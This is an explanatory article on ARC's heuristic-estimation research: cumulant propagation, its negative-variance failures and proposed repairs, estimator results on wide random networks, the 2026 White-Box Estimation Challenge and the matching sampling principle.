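With one variable there is only one group, so κ(X) = E[X]. Two variables can form one group or two, so E[XY] = κ(X, Y) + E[X]E[Y], and κ(X, Y) is the covariance. Three variables can be divided in five ways:

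E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z)

The third-order cumulant, κ(X, Y, Z), is therefore the part of E[XYZ] that does not come from means and covariances. When X = z₁z₂, Y = z₁ and Z = z₂, every term made of means and covariances is zero, so the third-order cumulant equals E[XYZ], which is 1.

If X and Y are independent, every cumulant that involves both of them and no other variable is zero. The converse holds for bounded variables. Jointly normal variables have zero cumulants at third and higher orders, so *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes these higher-order cumulants as measuring how far a distribution departs from normal.

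For two variables, the presumption of independence means assuming κ(X, Y) = 0 unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Christiano and colleagues generalise this by presuming every unknown cumulant is zero. If we know the means and covariances of three variables, setting κ(X, Y, Z) to zero gives an estimate of E[XYZ]. If we also know the third-order cumulants, we can estimate a product of four variables in the same way.

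Setting unknown cumulants to zero is one way to choose what to presume when we have partial information, but there are others. In an earlier example, three events each have a probability of 10%, and each pair occurs together with a probability of 5%, so each covariance is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Setting the third-order cumulant to zero gives a probability of 0.001 + 3 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 1.3% that all three occur, while maximum entropy gives about 3.7%. Christiano and colleagues say they don't believe zero is the right guess, only that it is better than nothing and that there is no obvious way to improve it.

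### The rule for a product

The algorithm goes through the circuit in order and estimates the cumulants of each new value from those of earlier ones. For a sum, each cumulant is the sum of two others:

κ(U + V, R) = κ(U, R) + κ(V, R)

where R stands for any list of other values. For a product, the rule is

κ(UV, R) = κ(U, V, R) + sum of κ(U, R₁)κ(V, R₂)

where the sum covers every way of splitting R into two lists, R₁ and R₂, either of which can be empty. If R is empty, this is the formula for the mean of a product. If R contains one value, it is the rule for Cov(UV, W) with the missing term κ(U, V, W) restored. (The pseudocode that Christiano and colleagues print repeats U in the last factor, where it should have V.)

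The rule is exact, so errors come only from setting untracked cumulants to zero. But each cumulant of a product depends on a cumulant with one more entry, so the calculation can quickly require high-order cumulants.

Tracking one third-order cumulant, κ(P, z₁, z₂) with P = z₁z₂, is enough to correct the estimate for the second circuit, which computes z₁²z₂². The only nonzero term in the rule for this cumulant is κ(z₁, z₁)κ(z₂, z₂) = 1. The circuit next computes Pz₁, whose covariance with z₂ is κ(P, z₁, z₂) = 1. Multiplying by z₂ then gives a mean of 0 + 1 = 1.

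### An argument is a list of cumulants

In this system, an argument π is a list of cumulants to track. If a rule uses a cumulant that isn't on the list, the algorithm sets it to zero. With an empty list, every estimate except that of a constant would be zero, so one would normally include all the means, which gives mean propagation.

For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the six values in the circuit (two inputs, the constant, two sums and the product) have 21 variances and covariances. Besides the means, an argument needs only three of these:

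1. κ(z₂, z₂)
2. κ(1 + z₂, z₂)
3. κ(1 + z₂, z₁ + z₂)

The algorithm calculates each covariance from the one before, and the last corrects the mean of the product. Listing only the third covariance in an argument would have no effect, because the algorithm would calculate it from untracked covariances, which it treats as zero. To point out a correlation, one therefore has to trace it back to its source in the inputs.

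The algorithm merges several arguments by taking the union of their lists. A cumulant that appears on two lists counts only once, which avoids the double counting that made merging hard for products of normal variables.

A shorter list also makes the computation faster. A circuit with 1,000 values has about 500,000 variances and covariances, and about 8.4 trillion fifth-order cumulants. Tracking selected covariances takes time proportional to the circuit's size plus the list's length. For cumulants of any order, Christiano and colleagues put the time at roughly the square of the list's length, so a list of 10,000 would take on the order of 100 million steps. They note that for very high orders, tracking only selected cumulants can reduce the running time from exponential to polynomial.

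### Negative probabilities and negative squares

Christiano and colleagues state that cumulant propagation has five of the six properties they want, but lacks respect for proofs. It can give estimates that are provably impossible.

Suppose three events each have a probability of 10% and no two of them can happen together. The covariance of each pair is 0 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01. With the third-order cumulant set to zero, the estimated probability that all three happen is

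0.001 − 3 × 0.01 × 0.1 = −0.002, or −0.2%

The true probability is 0. If A, B and C are each 1 when the corresponding event happens and 0 otherwise, then ABC equals its own square, so this negative probability estimate is also a negative estimate for the average of a square. Christiano and colleagues believe that impossible probabilities and negative estimates for squares are closely connected, and they focus on the squares.

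Their main example has three variables, X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An argument has established that Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9, but it doesn't include Cov(X, Z). Expanding the square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z)

Cumulant propagation sets the missing covariance to zero and estimates the average of the square as −1.2.

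The estimate is impossible because it treats the missing covariance, Cov(X, Z), as zero, but the other values require it to be between 0.62 and 1. X and Z are both close to Y, so they must be fairly close to each other.

Maximum entropy gives Cov(X, Z) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the average of the square becomes 0.42. With this covariance, X and Z are independent once Y is known, so the result agrees with Tao's "advanced heuristic". Cumulant propagation instead presumes that X and Z are uncorrelated, even though we have already found that both are strongly correlated with Y.

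The error grows with longer chains. Suppose each of 100 variables has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with the next, and an argument includes only these values. If we add the variables with alternating signs and treat all other covariances as zero, the estimated variance of the total is 100 − 2 × 99 × 0.9 = −78.2. Under maximum entropy, variables k places apart have covariance 0.9^k, so the variance is about 5.8.

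Covariance propagation avoids this problem if it tracks every covariance and uses the normal formula for the variance of a product. The covariances at each step are then those of an actual distribution, so no weighted sum can have a negative variance. The negative values arise from tracking only some pairs to save time.

### Three simple repairs

One could replace a negative estimate with zero whenever someone proves that the quantity is a sum of squares. Christiano and colleagues reject this because it discards the information that went into the estimate and puts the answer exactly at the edge of what is possible. They also object that a simple version violates linearity. In the example, the estimates for the separate terms would still add up to −1.2, but the estimate for the whole square would be 0.

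Linearity could be restored by raising Cov(X, Z) to 0.6, which makes the average of the square exactly zero. But 0.6 is still too low, and another square is now negative:

| Value used for Cov(X, Z) | Where it comes from | E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] | E[(X − 1.8Y + Z)²] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Default for untracked cumulants | −1.20 | −1.24 |
| 0.6 | Raising the first square to zero | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0.62 | Lowest possible value | 0.04 | 0 |
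| 0.81 | Maximum entropy | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Another option is to ignore the correlations that cause the trouble. Suppose A, B, C and D all have mean 0, Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1, and nothing else is known. Cumulant propagation estimates E[ABCD] as 1 × 1 = 1, and ignoring the covariances would give 0. Christiano and colleagues object that the two covariances are strong evidence about the product. They also worry that if an estimator ignored such evidence here, it might have to ignore nearly all of it.

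Maximum entropy is the most promising repair for covariances. If variables form a chain and the only covariances we know are between neighbours, maximum entropy estimates the covariance between any two other variables as the product of the covariances along the path between them, divided by the variances of the variables in between. The resulting variances are never negative, and an algorithm can calculate the variance of a weighted sum in time proportional to the number of variables. The same is true when the known pairs form a tree. For other patterns, Christiano and colleagues don't know how to calculate a good estimate as quickly.

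### When maximum entropy has no answer

For higher-order cumulants, there may be no maximum-entropy distribution at all. Suppose a single variable X has mean 0 and variance 1. Write κ₃ for κ(X, X, X), and so on. An argument has established that κ₃ = 0, κ₄ = 100 and κ₅ = 0, but it doesn't include κ₆. The partition formula gives

- E[X⁴] = κ₄ + 3 = 103
- E[X⁶] = κ₆ + 15κ₄ + 15 = κ₆ + 1,515

Setting κ₆ to zero then gives

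E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085

(Christiano and colleagues give −8,485 because they use 100 for the fourth moment.) For any distribution with these values, E[X⁶] must be at least 103² = 10,609, so κ₆ must be at least 9,094. This minimum occurs when X equals +√103 or −√103 with probability 1/206 each, and 0 otherwise.

To use maximum entropy here, we would look for the distribution with the highest entropy among those with variance 1 and a fourth moment of 103. The normal distribution has the highest entropy for that variance, but its fourth moment is only 3. We can raise the fourth moment to about 103 by changing the distribution slightly, so that X is close to +100 or −100 with probability one in a million. This adds about 100 to the fourth moment, since 100⁴ is 100 million. It adds only 0.01 to the variance, which we can offset by making the normal part slightly narrower,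 and the entropy barely changes.

Making the extreme values rarer and larger brings the entropy closer to that of the normal distribution without ever reaching it, so there is no best distribution. The sixth moment also grows without limit. It is about a million when the extreme values are ±100 and about 100 million when they are ±1,000. Christiano and colleagues don't think an estimate of infinity could be the basis for a reasonable algorithm.

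Sometimes a maximum-entropy distribution exists but is too hard to calculate. Suppose we know the joint distribution of any five of six variables and want the average product of all six. Christiano and colleagues can write the maximum-entropy answer as a sum of ratios of known quantities, but they know of no polynomial-time algorithm that approximates it.

### A prize for filling in covariances

Variance estimates can be negative even in circuits that only compute weighted sums of their inputs. Suppose 1,000 intermediate values are weighted sums of 1,000 inputs, and 1,000 outputs are weighted sums of the intermediate values. The variance of each output is a sum of a billion terms. If we track about 1,000 covariances between intermediate values, we include about a million of those terms and treat the rest as zero. This can be accurate if we track the right covariances, but it can also give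 a negative variance, as in the chain of 100 variables. When that happens, it isn't clear what to guess for the omitted terms.

ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for solving either of two versions of this problem. Both concern positive semidefinite matrices, the possible covariance matrices, which give every weighted sum a variance of at least zero. In both versions, an n × n matrix has k known entries, and the algorithm may take only about nk steps, apart from logarithmic factors:

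- Given k entries, including all those on the diagonal, decide whether some choice of the missing entries makes the matrix positive semidefinite.
- Given a matrix A and k entries of AAᵀ (the covariances of the weighted sums whose weights are the rows of A), find a positive semidefinite matrix that has those entries.

The second problem always has a solution, because AAᵀ itself is positive semidefinite. But calculating AAᵀ in full by the ordinary method takes about n³ steps. If k is close to n, the algorithm can take only about n² steps.

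Nobody solved either problem completely. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* reports three partial awards of $500 and concludes that there is probably no simple solution. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos received one for an analysis in a comment on *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, where they noted that a natural way to complete the matrix is to fill every gap with zero. Checking whether the result is positive semidefinite means checking whether its smallest eigenvalue is negative, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the first problem is at least as hard as this check.

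### Asking for less

In early 2023 ARC hoped for an estimator that would give every weighted sum a nonnegative variance, whatever arguments it received. After the contest, ARC no longer expected a natural estimator to have this property. Neyman's impossibility result for circuits also supported this view. Given that result, a fast estimator with the other desired properties is unlikely to be able to use one general proof that f(x) ≥ 0 for all x to produce nonnegative estimates for every x.

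ARC therefore proposed a weaker requirement. If someone supplies a proof that the variance of a particular weighted sum is at least zero, the estimate of that variance must be too. Variance estimates for other weighted sums can still be negative until someone supplies proofs about them.

For X, Y and Z, a proof about (X − 2Y + Z)² would force the estimator to raise the missing covariance from 0 to at least 0.6. If the estimator raised it only to 0.6, a proof about (X − 1.8Y + Z)² would force it up to at least 0.62. At each stage the estimates would satisfy linearity, because they would all come from a single table of covariances. The table would change whenever a new proof showed that it implied a negative variance.

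This matches the original definition of respect for proofs, but it doesn't determine what the new estimate should be. An estimator could meet the requirement by moving to 0.6 and then 0.62, although maximum entropy gives a good reason to prefer 0.81.

### Permanents as a hard case

Christiano and colleagues suggest permanents as another test for any proposed repair. The permanent of a matrix adds up the products of every choice of entries that takes one from each row and column. For a positive semidefinite matrix, the permanent equals a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. But if an argument lists only some of the choices, the estimate is the sum of their products, which can be negative.

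Consider the 3 × 3 matrix with 1 in each diagonal position and −½ everywhere else. Its permanent has six terms:

- The choice of all three diagonal entries contributes 1.
- Each of the three choices with one diagonal entry contributes ¼.
- Each of the two choices with no diagonal entries contributes −⅛.

The permanent is 1.5, but an argument that lists only the last two choices gives an estimate of −¼. Raising the estimate to zero would mean assuming that the missing terms exactly cancel the ones already found.

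Cumulant propagation has a similar problem with E[(X₁X₂X₃)²], where the three variables are jointly normal and the matrix gives their covariances. The average is the sum of the same six terms, each multiplied by a power of 2. The true value is again 1.5, but cumulant propagation gives −1 if it tracks the three covariances and none of the variances.

Christiano and colleagues know a better estimator for permanents when the listed choices correspond to permutations that commute, meaning that the order in which any two are applied doesn't matter. They can then treat each term as the correlation between two random variables and fill in the missing correlations using maximum entropy. They don't know how to extend this to an arbitrary list.

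### Repairs designed for neural networks

Wu's thesis offers a way to prevent negative estimates for squares. The method uses a family of distributions that are easy to work with, such as joint normals, and replaces the distribution after each step of the calculation with the closest member of the family. Each estimate is then an average over an actual distribution, so the average of a square can't be negative. Wu calls methods of this general type deduction-projection estimators.

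Covariance propagation fits this description when it tracks every covariance, but Wu notes that cumulant propagation above second order does not. Setting the missing cumulants to zero may produce a list that doesn't belong to any distribution, as the example with κ₄ = 100 shows. Projecting onto joint normals would avoid the impossible answer in that example, but only by discarding the value of κ₄. Wu suggests using richer families instead, such as mixtures of normal distributions.

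This approach also changes the role of arguments. Wu says we can think of them as gone, because the designer has built the relevant insights into the estimator, or as corresponding to the choice of family. Either way, we can no longer combine two people's arguments simply by taking the union of two lists.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* fixes a different problem, with cumulants that include the same value more than once. The product rule calculates the variance of P = z₁z₂ from the three-way cumulant κ(z₁, z₂, P), so an algorithm that tracks only pairs would leave it out and estimate the variance as 0 instead of 1. In a wide random network, approximating the covariances between different neurons does little harm because they are usually small, but variances are not small.

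The method therefore calculates "power cumulants", which involve powers of a neuron's output, such as its square. At second order, it calculates the variance of each neuron's output exactly for a normally distributed input, and approximates only the covariances between neurons. This version can't give a weighted sum of neurons a negative variance, because the approximate covariances form a valid covariance table when combined with variances slightly smaller than the exact ones. Replacing those variances with the exact ones can only increase the variance of a weighted sum. This reasoning doesn't extend to third and higher orders.

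Keeping only low-order cumulants can also leave out the ones that matter most. ARC doesn't expect the method to work for two-layer networks with arbitrary second-layer weights, because the largest cumulants in these networks may be high-order.

Even when the estimated covariances are valid, correcting them can make the final estimate less accurate. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, Henry (2026) tested second-order propagation on random networks with 32 layers. Replacing the estimated covariances with the true ones after every layer increased the final mean squared error by about two thirds, because errors in the covariances had been partly cancelling errors in the means.

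## How do these estimators perform against random sampling?

On wide random networks with a few layers, cumulant propagation is much more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation. On networks with 32 layers it is less accurate, and sampling methods led a 2026 contest on such networks.

Sampling is hard to beat because its accuracy doesn't depend on how complicated a network is. If the output has variance σ² over random inputs, the average of N runs has a mean squared error of σ²/N. Sampling therefore needs a hundred times as many runs to match a method that has a hundredth of its error for the same amount of computation.

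### Deduction–projection estimators

Most of the Alignment Research Center's alternatives to sampling are deduction–projection estimators. As its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains, these alternate between a deduction step, which carries out one part of the computation exactly, and a projection step, which replaces the result with a simpler description because exact descriptions would grow exponentially.

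Given k random vectors v₁, …, v_k in n dimensions, the problem is to estimate the probability that a random normal vector x has a nonnegative dot product with all of them. Let hᵢ(x) be 1 if vᵢ·x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so that the probability is the average of the product h₁h₂…h_k. The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time, replacing the product after each step with the closest polynomial of low degree.

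Suppose there are two vectors of length 1 whose dot product is 0.5, and the estimator keeps polynomials of degree 1:

1. The closest such polynomial to h₁ is 0.5 + 0.399(v₁·x).
2. Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging gives 0.5 × 0.5 from the constant and 0.399 × 0.399 × 0.5 from the other term.

The estimate is 0.25 + 0.080 = 0.330, and the true probability is ⅓. Keeping only the constant would give 0.25, the same estimate as presuming that the two conditions are independent.

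To compete with n^d random samples, the estimator keeps polynomials up to degree d. A higher degree makes the estimate more accurate but takes more compute. Fitting the polynomials by ordinary regression would be too slow, so ARC uses Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when the input is normally distributed.

Low-degree polynomials are a good choice here because they capture the parts of the product so far that are likely to correlate with the remaining factors. The estimator needs to keep these parts because the final answer is the average of the product so far times the remaining factors. These parts can be identified from the distribution of the random vectors.

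In cumulant propagation, the description is a list of cumulants. The deduction step computes the cumulants of the next layer, and the projection step drops those that contribute too little to justify the compute they require. In practice, one approximate calculation does both. This is a looser use of the term than Wu's.

### Products of random factors

Several other hard quantities are also averages of products of random factors. Alignment Research Center compares its methods with sampling on four of them:

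| Quantity | Performance against sampling |
|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying random dot-product conditions | Roughly matches or beats it, up to logarithmic factors |
| Number of solutions of a random formula with three-variable clauses | Roughly matches or beats it, up to logarithmic factors |
| Permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones | Falls further behind |
| Permanent of a random matrix of +1s and −1s | Matches it trivially |

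The last case is trivial because 0 is a very good guess. The permanent is a sum of n! pairwise uncorrelated products, each equal to +1 or −1. Its mean is 0 and its variance is n!, so guessing 0 has a mean squared error of n!. Sampling N of the products and scaling up has a mean squared error of about (n!)²/N, so it needs about n! samples to do as well as the guess, or 2.4 × 10^18 for a 20 × 20 matrix.

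When the entries are zeros and ones, the products can't cancel, and products that share entries are positively correlated. An estimator then has to account for the overlaps.

### Wide random networks

ARC's most detailed results are in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network. At width n, each layer takes n numbers, multiplies them by an n × n table of weights, and applies an activation function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

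The inputs and weights are all independent normal variables with mean 0. Each input has variance 1 and each weight has variance 2/n. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output over random inputs. Most of the theory of wide networks instead concerns the average over random weights for a fixed input.

The update rules for cumulants cover additions and multiplications, but ReLU is neither. The method therefore expands it in Hermite polynomials. For an input z with mean 0 and variance 1, the expansion begins

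ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1)

If two such inputs are jointly normal with covariance ρ, the covariance of the two outputs is 0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² plus much smaller terms. In a random network of large width n, ρ is typically about 1/√n for two different neurons, or 0.06 at width 256, so the first term gives nearly all of the output covariance.

For the variance of a single neuron's output, ρ is 1, and the first term gives 0.25, but the true value is 0.341. Power cumulants correct this error. When ARC removed both them and a related correction, the final error stopped falling with width.

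Let K be the highest order of cumulant that the method tracks. For a fixed number of layers, its mean squared error is at most a constant times 1/n^K. ARC proved two theorems about the cost of reaching an error of order ε², for which sampling takes on the order of n²/ε² steps:

- Cumulant propagation can always match sampling's n²/ε² steps, up to a constant factor, provided that ε shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n.
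- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², a more compact way of storing the cumulants reduces the cost to n/ε² steps, a saving of a factor of n.

Both theorems assume polynomial activation functions, so they don't cover ReLU. ARC believes the theorems can be extended to ReLU with more work, and used ReLU in most of its experiments.

### Measured gains

The experiments covered widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers, with five random networks for each setting. For the true averages, ARC used about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256, the best versions of cumulant propagation compare with sampling as follows:

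| Hidden layers | Result for the same number of operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times more accurate |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times more accurate |
| 8 | Less accurate once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

On networks with four hidden layers, cumulant propagation beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads the sampled inputs more evenly, improved sampling by a factor of at most about 10. Two other activation functions gave results similar to ReLU's.

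These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When the methods are compared by running time, cumulant propagation often does worse than random sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that has not been seriously optimised for the hardware.

### Rare events

To test estimates of small probabilities, ARC used networks of width 256 with three ReLU layers and a final layer that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. A network's average output is therefore the probability that this input exceeds 3. Third-order cumulant propagation took about as much computation as 5,695 random samples.

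Sampling does badly when the probability p is below 1/N. Usually none of the N samples exceeds the threshold, and the estimate is 0. Occasionally one does, and the estimate is far too high. The root-mean-square error is about 1/√(Np) times p. When p is a hundredth of 1/N, or about 2 in a million, the error is ten times p, so always guessing 0 would be better.

At the same probability, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%. It was more accurate than every alternative down to probabilities of about 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method was much better than guessing 0.

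One alternative used samples to estimate only the mean and variance before the threshold, and assumed a normal distribution. Another also estimated the third cumulant from samples, which helped. But cumulant propagation calculated the third cumulant more accurately than sampling did.

This result is the most relevant to ARC's interest in rare failures, though a probability of 2 in 100 million is still much higher than the 1 in 10^18 chance of failure in ARC's motivating example.

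### Training without samples

Developers normally train a network by estimating its average error from samples and adjusting the weights to reduce that error. A cumulant estimate of the error changes smoothly with the weights, so it can replace the sampled estimate. ARC tried this by training a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16.

The method treats the two networks as a single network that receives the same input twice. If A and B are corresponding outputs of the teacher and the student, the average squared difference is

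E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Second-order propagation estimates every term on the right-hand side. The student learned to imitate the teacher, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training using similar compute. This may be because sampling errors differ at each training step and partly cancel, whereas the cumulant estimate has a consistent bias. The accuracy guarantees also hold only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

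### What "wide" and "random" exclude

The theorems apply as the width n grows while the number of layers stays fixed. ARC conjectures that the error with L hidden layers is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and its measurements roughly agree. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth in this way. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method, which reasons deductively from the network's structure, can match sampling when the depth grows in proportion to the width. The same question is open for a network of fixed width as the required accuracy increases.

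In narrow networks, tracking higher-order cumulants can make the estimate worse. The inputs also have to come from a known formula, so the method can't yet estimate the average over a collection of real images or documents.

Results for networks with random weights don't cover trained networks. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method would drop them. The Alignment Research Center suspects that an estimator would need advice about which cumulants to keep, updated at each training step. It compares handling random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating the advice to the much harder inductive step.

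These results don't test how an estimator uses arguments. A random network has no special structure to point out, so the algorithm receives no arguments and gives only its default estimate, G(Y | ∅).

### The 2026 contest

To improve on its methods for deeper networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants wrote programs to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks, and could use sampling. AIcrowd ranked entries by their mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget they used, with a lower limit on that share. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC wrote that it "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

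AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. The networks in that phase had 32 layers and a width of 256, and the budget allowed about 65,000 runs of each.

Henry measured ARC's second-order method on these networks and found an error about 39 times that of Henry's own sampling entry. This overstates the weakness of the method, because it uses only about 1.4% of the budget. Henry also surveyed the published entries, under a username, in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). Multiplying each error by the share of the budget gives a fairer comparison with plain sampling:

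| Method | Mean squared error | Share of budget | Error relative to plain sampling at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order cumulant propagation | 6.3 × 10^-5 | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| The same with fitted corrections | 5.9 × 10^-6 | 17% | 1.5 |
| Third-order propagation with some fourth-order information | 2.7 × 10^-6 | 62% | 2.6 |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10^-7 | 100% | 1 |
| Fixed, evenly spread inputs | 2.4 × 10^-7 | 64% | 0.24 |
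| Evenly spread inputs with a cumulant-based correction | 1.9 × 10^-7 | 48% | 0.14 |

The 1.4% comes from ARC's published operation counts, while the other shares also account for running time. All these figures are provisional, because they come from the public leaderboard and participants' own reports. The final rankings depend on a separate run with new networks. A late rescoring removed two leading entries whose errors were too small for any published method to explain.

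The entry in the fifth row, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), runs every network on the same carefully chosen set of inputs. One set of this kind has 66,048 directions: 129 groups of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. According to jamesrahenry, the participant Kellen Heraty proved that, in an idealised model of infinitely wide networks, no fixed set of that size with nonnegative weights can reduce the expected error below this set's by more than about 0.02%. The method uses no random numbers, but it is still inductive in ARC's sense.

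Team Puffi's entry, in the last row, combines the two approaches. It estimates the averages at the ninth layer using cumulants, compares them with the averages over the chosen inputs, and uses the difference to correct the final result. This reduced the error by 17.6%, so cumulants helped even where they couldn't replace sampling.

### Why cumulant propagation fails in deep networks

Henry found that the individual steps are accurate. Given the true means and covariances from the previous layer, second-order propagation has an error of 1.2 × 10^-6 at layer 32. When each layer instead uses the estimates from the previous one, the error is 52 times larger. Restoring the true means before every layer removes nearly all of the increase, so it comes mainly from small errors in the means that build up across layers.

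Henry's corrected version, in the second row of the table, adjusts each layer using coefficients fitted to the errors that built up in earlier trials. It also uses some information from 4,096 sampled inputs, so it isn't purely mechanistic.

Tracking more cumulants takes a lot of compute at this depth. By ARC's operation counts, the third-order method would need about 1.7 times the Phase 1 budget. Team Puffi's separate mechanistic entry, in the third row, stores fourth-order information in a compressed form. Its error was about half that of the full fourth-order method, and it used roughly 1/200 of the compute. Its error was still about eight times that from evenly spread inputs on the same networks.

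For Phase 2, the organisers halved the depth to 16 layers and increased the width to 1,024, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The larger budget again allowed about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling's accuracy relative to the output variance should have stayed about the same. If ARC's conjecture about depth is right, the error bound for second-order propagation fell by a factor of 64. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

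### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC conjectured that mechanistic estimation can match sampling for any network, including a trained one, if the estimator is given a suitable explanation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

Let M be an architecture, such as an MLP of a certain size, and let θ be its weights. The network takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For each c, let Y_c be the average output over x. The principle states that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

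- G takes at most a constant times 1/ε² as long as one run of the network.
- The average over c of (G(Y_c | π) − Y_c)² is at most ε² times the average over c of the variance of the output.
- G is mechanistic.

Random sampling with 1/ε² runs meets the first two conditions, so the principle would be trivial without the third, which requires the estimator to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

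The context c prevents π from just containing the answer, as it could if there were only one quantity to estimate. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers for every c, so it has to describe something about the network that helps with most of them.

ARC's argument for the principle is that a difference too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose presuming independence gives a circuit an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several gates share an input, π can include that fact. If instead the output depends on only 10 of the input bits and happens to be 1 in 49% of the 1,024 cases, π can specify those bits and the estimator can check every case.

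If there is time to check only 512 of the 1,024 cases, the estimator checks those and leaves the rest at 0.5. If the outputs are like fair coin tosses, its mean squared error is about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random samples. The gain is modest because there is little structure left to use, so ARC conjectures only that estimators can match sampling in general. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks.

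### Objections to the principle

One objection readers raised to ARC's proposal was that averaging random runs is a weak standard, since statisticians have better sampling methods. Importance sampling, for example, draws more samples from the inputs that matter most and reweights the results.

ARC replied that the principle almost covers these methods already. Any sophisticated sampling method that is right on average can be treated as a new network whose random input is the method's coin tosses and whose average output is the quantity we want. Applied to this network with ε = 1, the principle gives a mechanistic estimate at least as accurate as the sampling method's, in about the same time. The argument is incomplete because it may require a different estimator for each sampling method.

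Another reader argued that the benefit comes from using structure, whether or not the method also samples. The contest results so far support this view, since the best documented entries combined sampling with knowledge of the network.

Even if an explanation exists, people might not be able to find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, in which an algorithm observes the training process and builds the explanation π in a comparable amount of time. ARC hopes to use such explanations to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then to train the network to reduce that estimate.

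*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* points out that this ambitious conjecture implies one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. ARC's work on trained weights has so far covered networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. In 2025 ARC had a partial solution, in which π supplies a table of coefficients describing the trained function.

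### A weaker goal than the original one

The matching sampling principle is much less demanding than the 2022 proposal by Christiano and colleagues, which called for a heuristic estimator that could handle any mathematical quantity and combine whatever arguments people gave it. The principle allows each architecture to have its own estimator, which receives one explanation chosen to help it and doesn't have to check whether the explanation is true.

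The estimates also only need to be accurate on average over c. ARC can't require accuracy for every c, because c might encode an arbitrary program and the same π has to be used for every c. The principle doesn't require linearity or respect for proofs, so an estimator could satisfy it and still sometimes give a negative estimate for the average of a square.

In exchange, ARC gets a testable standard for when a method is good enough, which it says it previously lacked. The most general case still comes close to requiring a universal estimator, though. If M can run any program for a limited time, an estimator for M would also work for every other architecture.

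### Can estimators always do better than sampling?

ARC later conjectured that mechanistic estimators can always beat sampling by at least a small margin. It stated this in terms of cumulative squared error, which is infinite for sampling because the squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A finite total requires the error to fall slightly faster than 1/N, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup.

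Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that this is possible for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula and, even in the worst case, the covariance of the output of a series of linear operations. But an internal OpenAI model, in a collaboration with ARC, found a counterexample to the general conjecture and proved that it was valid. The original principle, which requires only a match with sampling, remains open.

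## What if arguments are chosen to mislead, or no argument exists?

Unlike an estimator built for the matching sampling principle, a general heuristic estimator has to accept arguments from anyone, including someone who wants it to give a wrong answer.

Suppose a sum has a million terms, each +1 or −1, with no visible pattern. The default estimate is 0. If the signs were fair coin tosses, the true total would typically be within about 1,000 of that. Someone then finds all the positive terms, about 500,000 of them, and submits a proof of each one's value but no proofs about the negative terms. By linearity, the estimate is the total of the proved terms plus 0 for each of the others, so it rises to about 500,000. The estimate is now wrong by about 500 standard deviations, even though every proof is valid.

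Even one valid argument can make an estimate worse, so Christiano and colleagues looked for weaker guarantees that might hold even when arguments are cherry-picked. They found counterexamples to three of them.

### Estimates that never settle

One might hope that the estimate would settle near the truth once the estimator had received enough good arguments. This fails for the infinite series

X = f(1)/1^s + f(2)/2^s + f(3)/3^s + …

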